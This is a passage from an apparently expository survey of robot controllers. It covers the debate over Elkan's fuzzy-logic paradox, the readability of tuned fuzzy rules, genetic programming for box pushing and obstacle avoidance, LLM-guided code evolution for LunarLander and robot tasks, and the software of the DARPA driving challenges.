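Enrique Ruspini, one of Flakey's designers, replied that fuzzy logic never accepted all the equivalences of ordinary logic. For example, "A or not A" is not always fully true, because $\max(t, 1-t)$ equals 1 only when $t$ is 0 or 1. George Klir and Bo Yuan added that Elkan was imposing an outside requirement on the system and then blaming it for the result. The argument went on for years, and Bělohlávek and Klir were still clarifying what the theorem meant in *On Elkan's theorems* (2007). The theorem hardly matters for robots. Elkan himself said that it was "not an issue" for fuzzy controllers, because they don't perform chains of inference.

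His practical argument has more force. Elkan found that nearly all fuzzy controllers in use had five features in common:

- They had fewer than 100 rules, and often fewer than 20.
- No rule used another rule's conclusion as a condition.
- The rules linked readings directly to settings, without a causal model of the process.
- People or learning algorithms had tuned the numbers.
- The controllers used fuzzy operators such as minimum and maximum.

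Elkan argued that the first four explain the success because they make it possible to solve the *credit assignment problem*, which is working out what part of a system to change when one knows only how well the whole performed. If a robot with 15 rules in a flat list keeps clipping corners, only a few of those rules fire at a corner, and changing one of them mostly doesn't affect the robot's behaviour elsewhere. A small change in a number also has a small effect. In the two-rule controller, raising the sharp turn from 30° to 35° changes the output at 640 mm from 18° to 21°. Any rule-based method with tunable numbers has these advantages, so he considered the fifth feature inessential.

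Elkan also searched databases of more than 1.3 million papers and found no report of a deployed expert system that relied mainly on fuzzy logic to reason about uncertainty. Feedback to students at the University of Edinburgh pointed out that he had missed some fuzzy expert systems, including CADIAG-2. He expected larger fuzzy controllers to have the same problems as other large rule-based systems, which become hard to maintain and can fail when a rule lacks necessary knowledge.

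### Replies to Elkan

Hamid Berenji of NASA's Ames Research Center argued that the small number of rules, which Elkan had treated as an alternative explanation to fuzzy logic, is a result of fuzzy logic. A fuzzy condition covers a wide range of readings, and the controller interpolates between rules, so it needs fewer of them. In the obstacle example, two rules produce every turn between 0° and 30°, while a controller with true-or-false rules would need 30 to change the turn in steps of 1°. If small size makes a controller easy to tune, then that ease is partly due to fuzzy conditions.

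Berenji also denied that all fuzzy controllers were shallow. He cited Sugeno's helicopter controller and Flakey, in which some rules determined how much weight other rules received. He thought depth was a poor measure of complexity, because an engineer can often compile a chain of two rules into a single rule with two conditions.

Mamdani explained more specifically why the method works. The standard industrial controller, PID, has a few numbers that affect its response in every situation, so improving it in one can make it worse in another. Changing a fuzzy rule affects the response only in neighbouring situations, and interpolation keeps the response smooth between rules. He agreed with Elkan that industrial success can't prove a logic correct, but concluded from this that there was no paradox to explain.

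Berenji's and Mamdani's replies make a good case for interpolating between local rules, but they don't show that interpolation has to use Zadeh's operators. Klir and Yuan, who rejected nearly everything else in Elkan's article, wrote that most simple fuzzy controllers on the market were not explicitly based on fuzzy logic, and described these controllers as a way of approximating a control function. Jeff Pelletier, a philosopher and logician, thought that a logic with a finite number of truth values could do everything fuzzy engineers wanted.

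One way to settle such questions is to change the disputed part and see whether performance suffers. B. Chandrasekaran described a test like this on Mycin, an expert system for medical diagnosis. Two researchers made the certainty values in its rules much coarser, and it solved the same cases as well as before. The knowledge in the rules evidently mattered more than the precision of the numbers. Mycin doesn't control movement, though, and a robot with coarser degrees of membership in its fuzzy rules would turn in visible steps.

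In *Elkan's 'Paradox' and the Correctness of Fuzzy Logic*, Serchuk later rejected Elkan's sharp distinction between controllers and expert systems, but still held that supporters of fuzzy logic have to give a positive reason for using it to model vagueness.

### Rules multiply

Elkan's first feature, a small number of rules, is hard to keep as the task grows. If a controller has $n$ inputs with $k$ labels each, such as "very near", "near", "medium", "far" and "very far", a complete table needs $k^n$ rules. Five labels on four inputs give $5^4 = 625$ rules. A fifth input raises the number to 3,125, and a table for Flakey's twelve separate sonar readings would need about 244 million. Ginsberg objected to the same growth in universal plans, although fuzzy designers start from a few labels instead of every possible reading.

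Using fewer labels shortens the table but makes the controller less accurate. With only "near" and "far", the turn changes along a straight line between 400 and 1,000 mm. Suppose the best turn at 700 mm is 8°, but the two rules give 15°. A third label, "medium", centred on 700 mm and paired with a turn of 8°, removes the error at that point. If the controller has four inputs with two labels each, adding a third label to one of them increases the table from 16 rules to 24. Klir and Yuan pointed out that fuzzy controllers are *universal approximators*: with enough rules, they can approximate any continuous control function as closely as desired, though this result gives no bound on the number of rules needed.

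Designers can avoid writing the full table in several ways. They can condense many sensor readings into a few meaningful inputs. They can divide the task into behaviours, as the SRI team did. Two behaviours with two inputs each need 25 rules apiece, instead of 625 for one table covering all four inputs, but no rule can then depend on inputs from both behaviours. Designers can also leave out conditions that don't matter. In the 625-rule table, a single rule that tests only one input replaces 125 complete ones. The number of conditions per rule is therefore a useful measure of readability alongside the number of rules.

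### Labels that lose their meaning

Automatic tuning can make a controller harder to read without adding any rules. Suppose "near" has Flakey's membership function and "medium" rises from 0 at 400 mm to 1 at 1,000 mm. At 700 mm each fits to degree 0.5, while "near" fits better at shorter distances and "medium" at longer ones. To reduce the robot's errors, a tuning algorithm might change "medium" so that it rises from 0 at 300 mm to 1 at 500 mm and falls back to 0 at 1,000 mm. An obstacle at 700 mm is now near to degree 0.5 and medium to degree 0.6. Everywhere between 500 and 1,000 mm, "medium" fits 1.2 times as well as "near", so a reader can no longer tell how the two words differ.

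The labels have lost *distinguishability*. A simple measure of this loss is the highest degree to which any one reading fits both labels, which rises from 0.5 to 0.875 in this example. *Coverage* is the opposite concern, that every reading should fit some label reasonably well. If "far" begins at 1,200 mm, an obstacle at 1,100 mm now fits none of the three labels, and no rule about distance fires.

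Nothing steers the tuning algorithm away from either fault unless its score penalizes them or the designer limits how far the labels can move. A more drastic solution is to fix the labels in advance and let the algorithm choose only the rules.

### Learning to follow a wall

*Quick Design of Fuzzy Controllers With Good Interpretability in Mobile Robotics* (Mucientes and Casillas, 2007) took this last approach. A simulated Nomad 200 robot had to follow a wall on its right from 51 cm away, at up to 61 cm per second. The controller had four inputs: the robot's distance from the right-hand wall, its position between the two walls, its speed, and its angle to the wall. Its outputs were acceleration and turning speed.

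A program, rather than a human driver, generated the training examples. It listed 5,070 situations spread evenly over the possible inputs, tried every available action in each, and kept the action that brought the robot closest to the ideal state. To measure closeness, it weighted errors in distance by 100, errors in speed by 10 and errors in angle by 1. Mucientes and Casillas chose these weights by intuition.

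The learning algorithm kept the labels fixed and evenly spaced, and searched for the set of conclusions that worked best together, so it could choose a rule that wasn't the best on its own. For example, suppose the ideal turn is 20° where "near" and "far" both fit to degree 0.5. Conclusions of 30° and 0° respectively give only 15°. Changing 30° to 40° corrects this turn, but makes the robot turn too sharply when it is very close. The algorithm took such effects into account over all the examples. It could also delete rules, and a penalty on the number of rules let the designer decide how strongly to favour short lists.

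Mucientes and Casillas tested the resulting controller ten times in each of six simulated environments that they hadn't used for training. They compared it with a version with a stronger penalty on rules, and with an earlier method based on a genetic algorithm, which improves candidate controllers by simulated evolution.

| Controller | Rules | Learning time | Labels | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
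| Main version | 52 | 4 min 5 s | Shared by all rules | Average speed 9% to 36% higher than the genetic version's |
| Stronger penalty on rules | 40 | Not reported | Shared by all rules | Much slower than the main version in three environments, worse distance in four |
| Genetic method | 46 | About 8 hours | Different for each rule | Slower than the main version in all six environments |

Cutting the list from 52 rules to 40 made the robot less accurate. With only 40 rules, sometimes none fired, and the robot kept its speed and steering. This is the expected trade-off between readability and accuracy, and the comparison is fairly clean because only the penalty changed.

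The genetic version doesn't fit the same pattern, because it was both harder to read and less accurate than the main version. It had fewer rules, but the method had merged labels until each rule had its own, so "high" no longer meant the same thing in every rule. The main version kept a slightly better distance from the wall in four environments and a clearly better one in a fifth. It changed speed more abruptly, though, which Mucientes and Casillas attributed to its faster driving around corners.

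Keeping a common vocabulary didn't reduce accuracy in this study. That doesn't prove it never does, because the two methods also searched differently and learned from different data. The genetic method used 23,085 examples, and when it had only the 5,070 from the main experiment, its controller couldn't complete the course in any environment. Mucientes and Casillas also chose the test environments and judged the readability of the rules themselves, without asking other people to predict the robot's behaviour from them.

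Their account of the 52 rules gives some idea of how a person might read them. They sorted the rules into eight groups by the robot's distance from the walls. When both walls are close, the rules straighten the robot and slow it down. When the left wall is further away, they allow more speed and a sharper left turn. The grouping helps because the 52 rules have four inputs each, or about 200 conditions in total.

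A reader also has to understand the inputs. The robot's angle to the wall, for instance, is a sum over several sonar sensors, weighted toward those that detect closer obstacles. In *Learning Fuzzy Controllers in Mobile Robotics with Embedded Preprocessing*, Rodríguez-Fdez, Mucientes and Bugarín (2014) noted that designing such a controller usually requires a separate first stage to turn sensor data into meaningful variables, and proposed including that stage in the learning.

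### What readability cost

These results suggest that how much accuracy a controller loses depends on how the designer makes it readable. Shorter rule lists made the wall-following robot less accurate, while fixed, shared labels did not visibly reduce its accuracy. *Design of a fuzzy controller in mobile robotics using genetic algorithms* describes another wall-following controller, whose designer can trade the number of rules against accuracy by adjusting a single parameter.

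Designers of recent programmatic policies still acknowledge a trade-off between readability and accuracy, but it can have a different cause. The designer of a fuzzy controller can recover accuracy by allowing more rules. In a language without loops, such as *DiPRL*'s, a longer program may not be enough, and the designer may have to extend the language.

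## Control programs produced by genetic programming

Mucientes and Casillas let an algorithm choose the conclusions of their fuzzy rules but fixed the inputs, labels and form of every rule. John Koza, a computer scientist at Stanford University, wanted to leave far more to the search. He held that people should tell a computer what counts as success and let a process modelled on natural selection write the program. In his 1989 paper *Hierarchical Genetic Algorithms Operating on Populations of Computer Programs*, he objected that existing methods typically require someone to specify the size and shape of a solution in advance, often in an unnatural way. In genetic programming, a program's size and shape change during the search along with its contents.

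Genetic programming is most attractive for tasks in which success is easy to recognize but hard to program. Anyone can see whether a robot has pushed a box against a wall, but writing the program is harder because the box rotates and slips away if the robot pushes it off-centre. Unlike with a compiled circuit, the reason to trust an evolved program is that it has already done the task in trials, even if nobody can explain how.

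### Breeding a program

Koza wrote each program as a tree. A small one for a wheeled robot might be

```
(IFLTE front 2 TL MF)
```

IFLTE stands for "if less than or equal". It runs its third branch if the value of the first is less than or equal to the value of the second, and its fourth branch otherwise. TL turns the robot left and MF moves it forward, so this robot turns left if something is within 2 feet ahead and otherwise moves forward. Each node of the tree counts as one *point*, so this program has five.

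The designer first chooses the nodes from which programs can be built. The *function set* contains the nodes with branches below them, such as IFLTE, and the *terminal set* contains the leaves, which here are sensor readings, constants and motor actions. Koza required *closure*, meaning that every function must accept whatever any other node returns, because random combinations would otherwise crash. A motor action therefore returns a number as well as moving the robot, so an evolved program can move the robot while testing a condition.

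The designer also writes a fitness measure, which turns a program's performance into a score. The computer does the rest:

1. Generate a population of random programs.
2. Run each program on the task and score it.
3. Pick parents, favouring programs with better scores.
4. Create the next generation, mostly by crossover, and copy some parents unchanged.
5. Repeat from step 2 until a program succeeds or the generations run out.

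One way to pick parents is by tournament. In *Robotic Control Using Hierarchical Genetic Programming*, Pilat and Oppacher (2004) drew seven programs at random for each tournament and used the best two as parents. In a population of 100, the program ranked 50th would become a parent in about 11% of the tournaments it was drawn for. Mediocre programs therefore leave some offspring, so any useful parts they contain can stay in the population.

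Subtree crossover picks a random point in each parent and swaps everything from that point down. In the example below, PROGN2 runs its two branches in order, TR turns the robot right, and "left" and "right" are the clearances on either side:

```
Parent 1:  (IFLTE front 2 TL MF)
Parent 2:  (PROGN2 (IFLTE left right TR TL) MF)

Child 1:   (IFLTE front 2 (IFLTE left right TR TL) MF)
Child 2:   (PROGN2 TL MF)
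```

Parent 1 always turns left at an obstacle, even into a corner. Parent 2 turns towards the side with more room, but does so on every pass, even when there is no obstacle. The swap exchanges TL in Parent 1 for the inner comparison in Parent 2. Child 1 drives forward until something blocks it and then turns towards the side with more room, while Child 2 drives in circles. The swap is made without regard to how well the children will perform, and Child 1 leaves more offspring only because it scores better when it runs.

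### Pushing a box to a wall

Koza had already evolved a wall-following program when he and James Rice applied genetic programming to box pushing in *Automatic Programming of Robots Using Genetic Programming* (1992). A simulated robot had to find a box in the middle of an irregularly shaped room and push it until it touched a wall. Twelve sonars spaced all around the robot measured the distance to the nearest object, and the robot could move forward, turn left or turn right. Koza and Rice took the task from researchers who had used reinforcement learning, which trains a controller from rewards, and argued that genetic programming needed much less human help.

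Every program had four trials, each from a different starting position and lasting up to 350 time steps. Fitness was the sum of the distances between the box and the nearest wall at the end of the trials, so a perfect program scored zero. A program that moved the box a foot closer to a wall therefore ranked above one that never reached the box. If only complete success had counted, nearly all the random programs in the first generation would have tied for last place, leaving selection no basis for choosing among them.

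Both versions of the experiment produced a successful program. By the time version 1 did so, it had scored 46 generations of 500 programs, including generation 0, for a total of 23,000 programs in 92,000 trials.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 500 | 2,000 |
| Generation with a successful program | 45 | 20 |
| Size of that program | 305 points | 207 points |
| Programs scored | 23,000 | 42,000 |
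| Simulated trials | 92,000 | 168,000 |
| Longest possible duration, one after another at one second a step | 373 days | 681 days |

The durations are upper limits, because a trial ends early if the box reaches a wall. Even so, version 1 would have taken too long to run on a single physical robot, and someone would have had to put the box back as many as 92,000 times.

Version 2 succeeded in its only run. Genetic programming depends on random choices at every step, so one successful run shows that the search can find a solution but gives little idea of how often it will. The larger population found a solution in fewer generations and with fewer points, but it needed nearly twice as many trials.

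### Evolution on a physical robot

In *Genetic Programming Controlling a Miniature Robot* (1995), Peter Nordin and Wolfgang Banzhaf evolved obstacle avoidance directly on a Khepera, a miniature wheeled robot with infrared proximity sensors. They did without a simulator by limiting each test of a program to 400 milliseconds. The population had only 30 programs, and a run took 40 to 60 minutes, enough for 6,000 to 9,000 tests.

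Koza and Rice started every program from the same four positions, but each program on the Khepera started in whatever situation the previous program had left behind. The Khepera tests were therefore unequal, since one program might start on open floor and the next at a wall. Nordin and Banzhaf accepted this because a program faced a new situation every time it entered a tournament. It could win once by luck, but its code would spread through the population only if it kept winning.

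They called the two parts of the score "pain" and "pleasure". Pain was the sum of the proximity readings, and pleasure rewarded driving straight and fast, since a robot could otherwise avoid all pain by standing still in an open space. Pilat and Oppacher, who based their own measure on this one, wrote it as

$$\text{fitness} = 10\,(|m_1| + |m_2| - |m_1 - m_2|) - \sum_{i=0}^{7} s_i,$$

where the motor speeds $m_1$ and $m_2$ run from −10 to 10 and each sensor reading $s_i$ runs from 0 to 1,023. A robot that drives straight at full speed across an empty floor scores 200. If it spins on the spot, with one motor at 10 and the other at −10, it scores 0. Close to a wall, a single sensor can subtract up to 1,023, so keeping clear of walls matters far more than speed.

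The formula also rewards some behaviour that the designer might not want. Driving straight backwards scores 200 as well, and a wide circle with the motors at 10 and 8 scores 160 as long as the circle stays clear of obstacles. In simulation, Pilat and Oppacher observed robots that had learned to circle or shuttle back and forth. Others learned to move smoothly around the whole environment and steer away from obstacles.

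Nordin and Banzhaf's programs were *linear genomes* rather than trees. Each was a list of 32-bit machine instructions, and each instruction did one piece of arithmetic on a few stored values. Pilat and Oppacher used a readable equivalent, in which an instruction might be `a = s2 + s3`. Crossover swaps whole instructions, so every child is still a valid program. Nordin and Banzhaf's *An On-Line Method to Evolve Behavior and to Control a Miniature Robot* (1996), which also describes the work, gives higher speed, lower memory requirements and better real-time behaviour as reasons for evolving machine code. The processor runs such a program directly, without an interpreter. In a patent that covers this kind of system, *Computer implemented machine learning and control system*, the software stores each program as an array of integers, edits the array as data, and then has the processor run it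 as a function.

The 1995 experiment had one unavoidable delay. However quickly the computer ran, it had to wait for the robot to move before it could score a program. Nordin and Banzhaf (1997), in *Real Time Control of a Khepera Robot using Genetic Programming*, therefore added a memory of past experience. The patent sets out the steps of such a scheme:

1. The robot reads its sensors, sets its motors and waits briefly.
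2. It reads the sensors again and calculates the score for that action.
3. It stores the original readings, the motor settings and the score together.
4. Meanwhile, genetic programming uses the stored records to evolve a program that predicts the score from readings and motor settings.
5. To choose its next action, the robot runs the best prediction program on many possible motor settings and uses the setting with the highest predicted score.

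If each motor had 21 speeds, for example, there would be 441 combinations to try in step 5. The computer can make that many predictions, and test thousands of candidate programs against the stored records, while the robot completes a single movement. Nordin and Banzhaf reported that the algorithm ran more than 2,000 times faster. Obstacle avoidance emerged only about 40 times faster, presumably because the robot still had to collect experience in real time, but this cut the learning time to 1.5 minutes.

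A robot that has learned to avoid walls will mostly record open floor, and these new records could eventually replace all the records of early collisions in its memory. The patent includes ways of protecting selected records, such as the earliest ones, from deletion.

In the memory version, the evolved program predicts scores for actions instead of choosing actions itself, and a separate search turns its predictions into motor commands. A reader of the program could learn how the robot rates a given action in a given situation, but would have to repeat the search to find out what the robot does.

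Nordin and Banzhaf believed that they were the first to control a real robot by genetic programming. They reported that the robot still avoided obstacles robustly after they moved it or the obstacles, and they also evolved programs that made it follow objects. Their experiments show that evolution on hardware is possible if a fraction of a second is enough to judge an action. Pushing a box across a room doesn't meet that condition, since the robot may have to drive for some time before it touches the box.

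### Evolved teleo-reactive programs

Pushing a box and avoiding walls require no stored model of the world. In *Evolving Hierarchical and Recursive Teleo-Reactive Programs through Genetic Programming*, Kochenderfer (2003) tried the more abstract block-stacking problems for which Nilsson had written *maketower* by hand. Kochenderfer kept Nilsson's triple-tower architecture and evolved only its T-R programs.

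An evolved program could consist of a main program and up to three subprograms, which could call one another and the main program, so recursion was possible. *Maketower* works because each call to itself passes on a shorter list of blocks, but a random variant that passes on the same list will call itself forever. Kochenderfer handled this by setting a maximum recursion depth that varied with the number of blocks in the world.

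The search used a population of 60,000 and took a few days on a 900-megahertz workstation. It produced two programs that Kochenderfer described as "completely general solutions", meaning that they can also solve block-stacking problems that were not used to score them.

There are infinitely many stacking problems, so success on unseen problems is good evidence of generality but cannot prove it. A proof would need an argument about the rules themselves, such as Nilsson's argument from the regression property. Crossover does nothing to preserve that property, and selection favours programs that have it only insofar as they solve more of the scored problems.

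### Evolved vision in a handwritten controller

In *The Simulated Evolution of Robot Perception*, Martin (2001) evolved only the part of a controller he considered hardest to write. His robot, about 60 by 75 cm, had to avoid obstacles using a single camera. Earlier evolved controllers that used video had reduced each image to three or sixteen pixels, which restricted them to carefully constructed surroundings. Martin wanted his robot to cope with ordinary office corridors.

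Martin divided the controller into an evolved vision program, which estimated the distance to the nearest obstacle in several directions, and a handwritten navigation program, which used the estimates to steer. Engineers already knew how to steer by sonar distances, so he could adapt existing designs for the navigation program.

Testing every vision program on the robot was impractical. One run evaluated 10,000 programs in each of 51 generations, and 510,000 one-minute drives would have taken almost a year. Simulating realistic images would have been a research project in itself. Instead, the robot wandered through two buildings under sonar control and recorded video. In six columns of each image, a person marked the lowest pixel that wasn't floor. Because objects generally stand on the floor, the height of that pixel in the image gives the distance to the object. A program's fitness depended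 on how closely its answers matched the person's.

Martin also noticed that successful handwritten vision programs spend most of their time moving a small rectangular window along a row or column of the image, so he included this operation in the function set to make good programs easier to evolve. Even so, the best evolved programs did barely better than a program that ignored the image and always gave the same answer.

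Martin then added a rough handwritten program to the initial population as a "seed", and evolution cut its error by a factor of 5.8. The best result was wrong by an average of 2.4 pixels per column, with individual errors capped at 20, and it came within two pixels of the human answer 60% of the time. Using a navigation program that he wrote around it, the robot drove along a hallway, made its turns and avoided obstacles it had not encountered before. Martin did not formally measure how long the robot ran between failures.

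The successful programs all scanned the image vertically, so Martin removed horizontal scanning from the language and ran three new experiments, one with images from the first building, one with images from the second, and one with both. All three achieved a fitness above 85% despite burned-out lights, noisy images and the robot's own shadow. A stripe of red carpet was persistently mistaken for an obstacle, but the other errors were brief. Martin later simplified the best programs to see how they worked, and found that all of them used different code for the bottom of the image than for the rest.

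Martin's results partly support Koza's position. Evolution found image-processing code that a person had not been able to write well, and Martin judged it about as good as existing handwritten systems. But evolution failed when he supplied only the goal and a very general language, and succeeded after he provided a draft solution or narrowed the language, which he learned to do by studying earlier successes.

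### Programs that keep growing

Evolved programs often get longer from one generation to the next even after their scores have stopped improving. Researchers call this *bloat*. Much of the added material is inert code, which has no effect on what the robot does. In the tree

```
(IFLTE front front MF X)
```

the value of "front" can never exceed itself, so X never runs, whether it contains one point or a hundred. In a linear genome, an instruction such as `c = s5 * 3` is inert if no later instruction uses c.

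Inert code can spread because it protects working code from crossover. In a program of ten points that all matter, any swap disturbs something useful. If the program also has 30 inert points, only a quarter of randomly chosen swap points fall in the working part. The two programs have the same score, but the padded one passes on its working part intact more often, so its descendants come to dominate. Inert code also spreads because many more long programs than short ones produce any given behaviour.

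Inert code is hard to identify by eye in a robot's program. In the tree `(IFLTE TL 2 MF MF)`, both outcomes of the comparison lead to the same action, but deleting the comparison would change the robot's path because evaluating TL turns the robot. For the same reason, the 305 and 207 points of the box-moving programs measure their length, not how much of each program the robot needed.

The simplest remedy is to limit program size. Martin allowed up to 6,000 nodes in his early experiments, and Pilat and Oppacher limited their trees to a height of 10. In Pilat and Oppacher's comparison, linear genomes kept the steadiest length but were the slowest to produce the more complex forms of obstacle avoidance. Another remedy is to subtract a small amount from a program's score for each node, much as Mucientes and Casillas penalized extra fuzzy rules. If the penalty is too large, though, a one-node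 program that only drives forward may outscore a longer one that has begun to avoid walls.

### Language models as a source of mutations

Koza's crossover combines pieces of code without regard to their meaning, so many of the resulting programs are useless and the search needs thousands of trials. Since 2025, several groups have kept the cycle of scoring and selection but used a large language model to write the new programs. *Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents one such system, which is simple enough to compare with Koza's step by step.

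The task was LunarLander, a standard simulation in which a spacecraft must land on a pad. The program receives eight numbers describing position, velocity, tilt, rotation and whether each leg is touching the ground. It can fire the main engine, the left engine, the right engine or none. It earns points for landing and loses points for crashing and for using fuel, and an attempt counts as a success if it scores at least 200.

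The system keeps a population of ten Python programs and scores each by its average reward over ten attempts. It then gives selected programs to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and prompts it to write new ones. Programs that crash receive the lowest score, so closure is no longer necessary. Guo and colleagues compared three ways of prompting the model. FunSearch gives it a series of programs ordered from worse to better and prompts it to continue the series. EoH uses separate prompts for different kinds of change, including crossover and adjusting numbers. EvoEngineer adds statistics from the attempts, descriptions of how the program failed and hints about the task, and it requires the model to explain its changes. The neural network in the comparison was trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method.

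| Method | Model calls | Average reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | None | −200 | 0% |
| EoH | About 45 | 6.2 ± 51.2 | 16% |
| FunSearch | About 45 | 9.1 ± 33.8 | 22% |
| EvoEngineer | About 45 | 66.6 ± 56.1 | 40% |
| EvoEngineer, longer run | About 200 | 143.6 | 70% |
| PPO network, one million steps | None | 214 ± 27 | 60% |

Guo and colleagues emphasize that the evolved program succeeded more often than the network, 70% of the time against 60%, but the difference is only one landing if each rate comes from ten attempts, as the scores did. They also attribute the 70% to the best program of the longer run, for which they report no variation between runs.

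The averages suggest the opposite, and they imply that the program's failures were severe. Successful attempts score at least 200, so if 70% succeeded and the overall average was 143.6, the other 30% averaged at most 12. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that evolved policies tend to either succeed clearly or fail completely.

The best program divides the descent into three stages:

| Height | Fires the main engine if falling faster than | Otherwise uses the side engines to correct |
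|---|---|---|
| Above 0.6 | 1.0 | Tilt and rotation |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.5 | Sideways drift, then tilt |
| 0.2 or below | 0.2 | Horizontal position |

Within each stage, the first true condition decides the action, as in a T-R program, so a reader can work out some of the controller's behaviour without running it. For example, a spacecraft that is both tilted and falling too fast fires its main engine before straightening up, so the engine also pushes it sideways.

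The biggest change from Koza's method is the source of new code. Koza's method could only combine the functions and terminals he supplied, and it relied on chance to arrange them. GPT-4o was trained on a vast amount of human code and can respond to a report that the craft crashes because it brakes too late. This probably explains why the longer run needed only about 200 model calls, whereas Koza and Rice's version 1 scored 23,000 programs, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. LunarLander is also a popular benchmark, so the model's training data probably included programs for it. Guo and colleagues warn that performance could degrade on tasks the model's training did not cover.

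The new method also gives the search much more context than the criterion for success, including hints about the task. With the same number of model calls, EvoEngineer's average reward was about seven times that of the other two approaches, although results varied widely between runs. Guo and colleagues attribute the higher reward to the extra context.

They also report that the longer run reduced the code from 80 lines to 59 while improving its score, which would be the opposite of bloat. In their main results, however, programs from the shorter EvoEngineer runs are 30 to 50 lines long, so it is unclear whether longer runs produce shorter programs.

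*Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) describes a system that also gives the language model visual evidence of how a program behaves. The system produced policies that performed about as well as PPO's on two standard control benchmarks.

*MEMENTO* (Sygkounas, Aregbede et al., 2026) applied the approach to longer tasks. A simulated Franka robot arm had to solve the Tower of Hanoi, and a simulated household agent had to find and handle objects that it could see only part of the time. Each new generation starts from the highest-scoring program of the previous one, and the language model produces new candidates in three ways. It makes a chain of small edits, with access to a list of edits that have already failed. It also makes larger changes to the starting program, and then combines the best result from each of these two methods.

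In these tasks, a robot completes many dependent actions before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded, so success alone gives the search too little guidance. Koza and Rice solved this problem by measuring how far the box was from a wall. Sygkounas and colleagues evolved the fitness measure as well. A language model writes several candidate scoring programs that rate the same recorded attempts by an initial controller. The model then compares the candidates several times, and a majority vote decides which one to develop further. After a set number of rounds, the search for a controller begins, with the winning scoring program held fixed.

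That search uses the evolved score and never the actual success rate, which the system records only for reporting. If the scoring program were poor, a controller could therefore raise its score without getting better at the task. In the experiments, the combination succeeded more often than Eureka and REvolve, two earlier evolutionary methods that Sygkounas and colleagues had adapted to evolve control code. The search failed in both domains without the evolved scoring program, as did programs that the language model wrote in a single attempt. Sygkounas and colleagues also ran the best Tower of Hanoi program on a physical Franka arm to show that transfer from simulation is feasible.

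## Hand-engineered driving software in the DARPA challenges

Koza wanted people to define success and leave the program to a search. Success was also easy to define in the DARPA driving competitions, where the car had to complete the course quickly without a driver, but large teams of engineers designed the software themselves. Nobody could check programs this large by reading them through, as one might with a short T-R program, so the teams relied on engineering practice. They divided the software into modules with separate jobs, gave the car an explicit set of driving states, tested it for months and planned what it should do when something went wrong.

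### The three races

DARPA announced the first competition in 2003. According to *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008), Congress wanted a third of American military ground vehicles to be unmanned by 2015, and the consensus was that existing research programmes couldn't deliver the technology. The first race seemed to confirm how far off the technology was. Carnegie Mellon University's Sandstorm went furthest, and Thrun's *Winning the DARPA Grand Challenge* gives the best distance as 7.3 miles, about 5% of the course.

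| | Grand Challenge, March 2004 | Grand Challenge, October 2005 | Urban Challenge, November 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 142 miles (229 km) of desert | 132 miles (212 km) of desert | About 53 miles (85 km), mostly streets, with traffic |
| Teams registered | 107 | 195 | 89 |
| Vehicles in the race | 15 | 23 | 11 |
| Finishers | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Winner | None | Stanley (Stanford), 6 h 54 min | Boss (Carnegie Mellon), 4 h 10 min |

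DARPA simplified the desert races in two ways. Two hours before the 2005 start, it gave each team a file of 2,935 points along the course, with speed limits and the width of the permitted corridor, so the cars didn't have to choose a route. When one robot caught up with another, officials paused the slower one so that the faster one could drive around it as a stationary obstacle. The Urban Challenge removed both simplifications. Each car received a street map and a list of checkpoints, and had to choose its own route and obey traffic rules among other moving vehicles.

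### From Stanley's sensors to its steering

Stanley was a Volkswagen Touareg with lasers, a camera and satellite antennas on its roof. *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006) describes about 30 software modules that ran in parallel without a master program. Each module timestamped its results and published them for other modules to use. A health monitor restarted any module that crashed or hung. The design resembled the three-layer controllers that Gat had described, but without their slow planner at the top.

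One module combined satellite, inertial and wheel measurements to estimate the car's position and tilt 100 times a second. Another used five lasers to map the ground up to about 22 metres ahead. It divided the ground into cells and marked a cell as an obstacle if two nearby laser points differed too much in height. A third module estimated where the edges of the road were so that the car could stay in the middle. Rocks and fence posts are mostly at the sides, so the car could avoid most of them without having to detect them.

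A planner compared possible paths ten times a second. The paths differed in how far and how quickly the car would shift sideways. A slow shift, or "nudge", was enough to follow the centre of the road, while avoiding a rock required a faster "swerve". The planner discarded paths that the car couldn't physically follow and scored the rest, penalizing those that hit obstacles, left the corridor or strayed from the middle of the road.

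The steering module then kept the car on the chosen path. Its basic rule was

$$\delta = \psi + \arctan\frac{kx}{u},$$

where $\delta$ is the angle of the front wheels, $\psi$ is the direction of the path relative to the car, $x$ is the distance of the front wheels from the path, $u$ is the speed and $k$ sets how strongly the car corrects. If $k$ is 1 per second and the car is parallel to the path but 1 metre to one side, the wheels turn 5.7° towards the path at 10 metres per second, and 11.3° at half that speed.

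Thrun and colleagues showed that in a simplified model of the car, a small error shrinks in proportion to $e^{-kt}$. If $k$ is 1 per second, a 1-metre error would fall to about 37 cm after one second. In the model, the tyres don't slip and the steering responds at once, so the team added corrections for slip and delay and tested the result on surfaces from pavement to deep mud.

### What Stanley learned from data

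Stanley's software was only partly hand-written. Its laser map originally labelled 12.6% of drivable ground as obstacles, because the lasers scanned so far ahead that a tiny error in the car's estimated tilt caused a large error in height. At 30 metres, an error of half a degree shifts a point by 26 cm, well over the 15 cm threshold for an obstacle. The team noticed that the false height differences grew with the time between the two laser readings, so they wrote a test that allowed for more error as that time increased.

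This test had several parameters that nobody knew how to set, so the team had a program learn them from human driving. A person drove only over clear ground, and the program treated the strip under the car as drivable and strips on either side as obstacles. It adjusted one parameter at a time, kept each change that improved the test's labels, and tried smaller changes when larger ones stopped helping. On separate test data, the share of drivable ground labelled as obstacles fell from 12.6% to 0.002%.

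The range of Stanley's lasers was enough for about 25 mph, but the team estimated that the car would need to reach 35 mph. During the race, the camera module learned the colours of a patch of road that the lasers had found to be clear, then looked for the same colours further ahead. In one test it adapted from pavement to grass in less than a second. But it classified the grass as undrivable until the car reached it, which is one reason the team never let the camera steer. Instead, the car slowed to 25 mph if the camera found no clear road within 40 metres.

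For rough ground, people designed a rule that slowed the car after a bump and then let it regain speed gradually, because one rut is often followed by more. Two numbers in the rule, how much shock to allow and how quickly to speed up again, also came from human driving.

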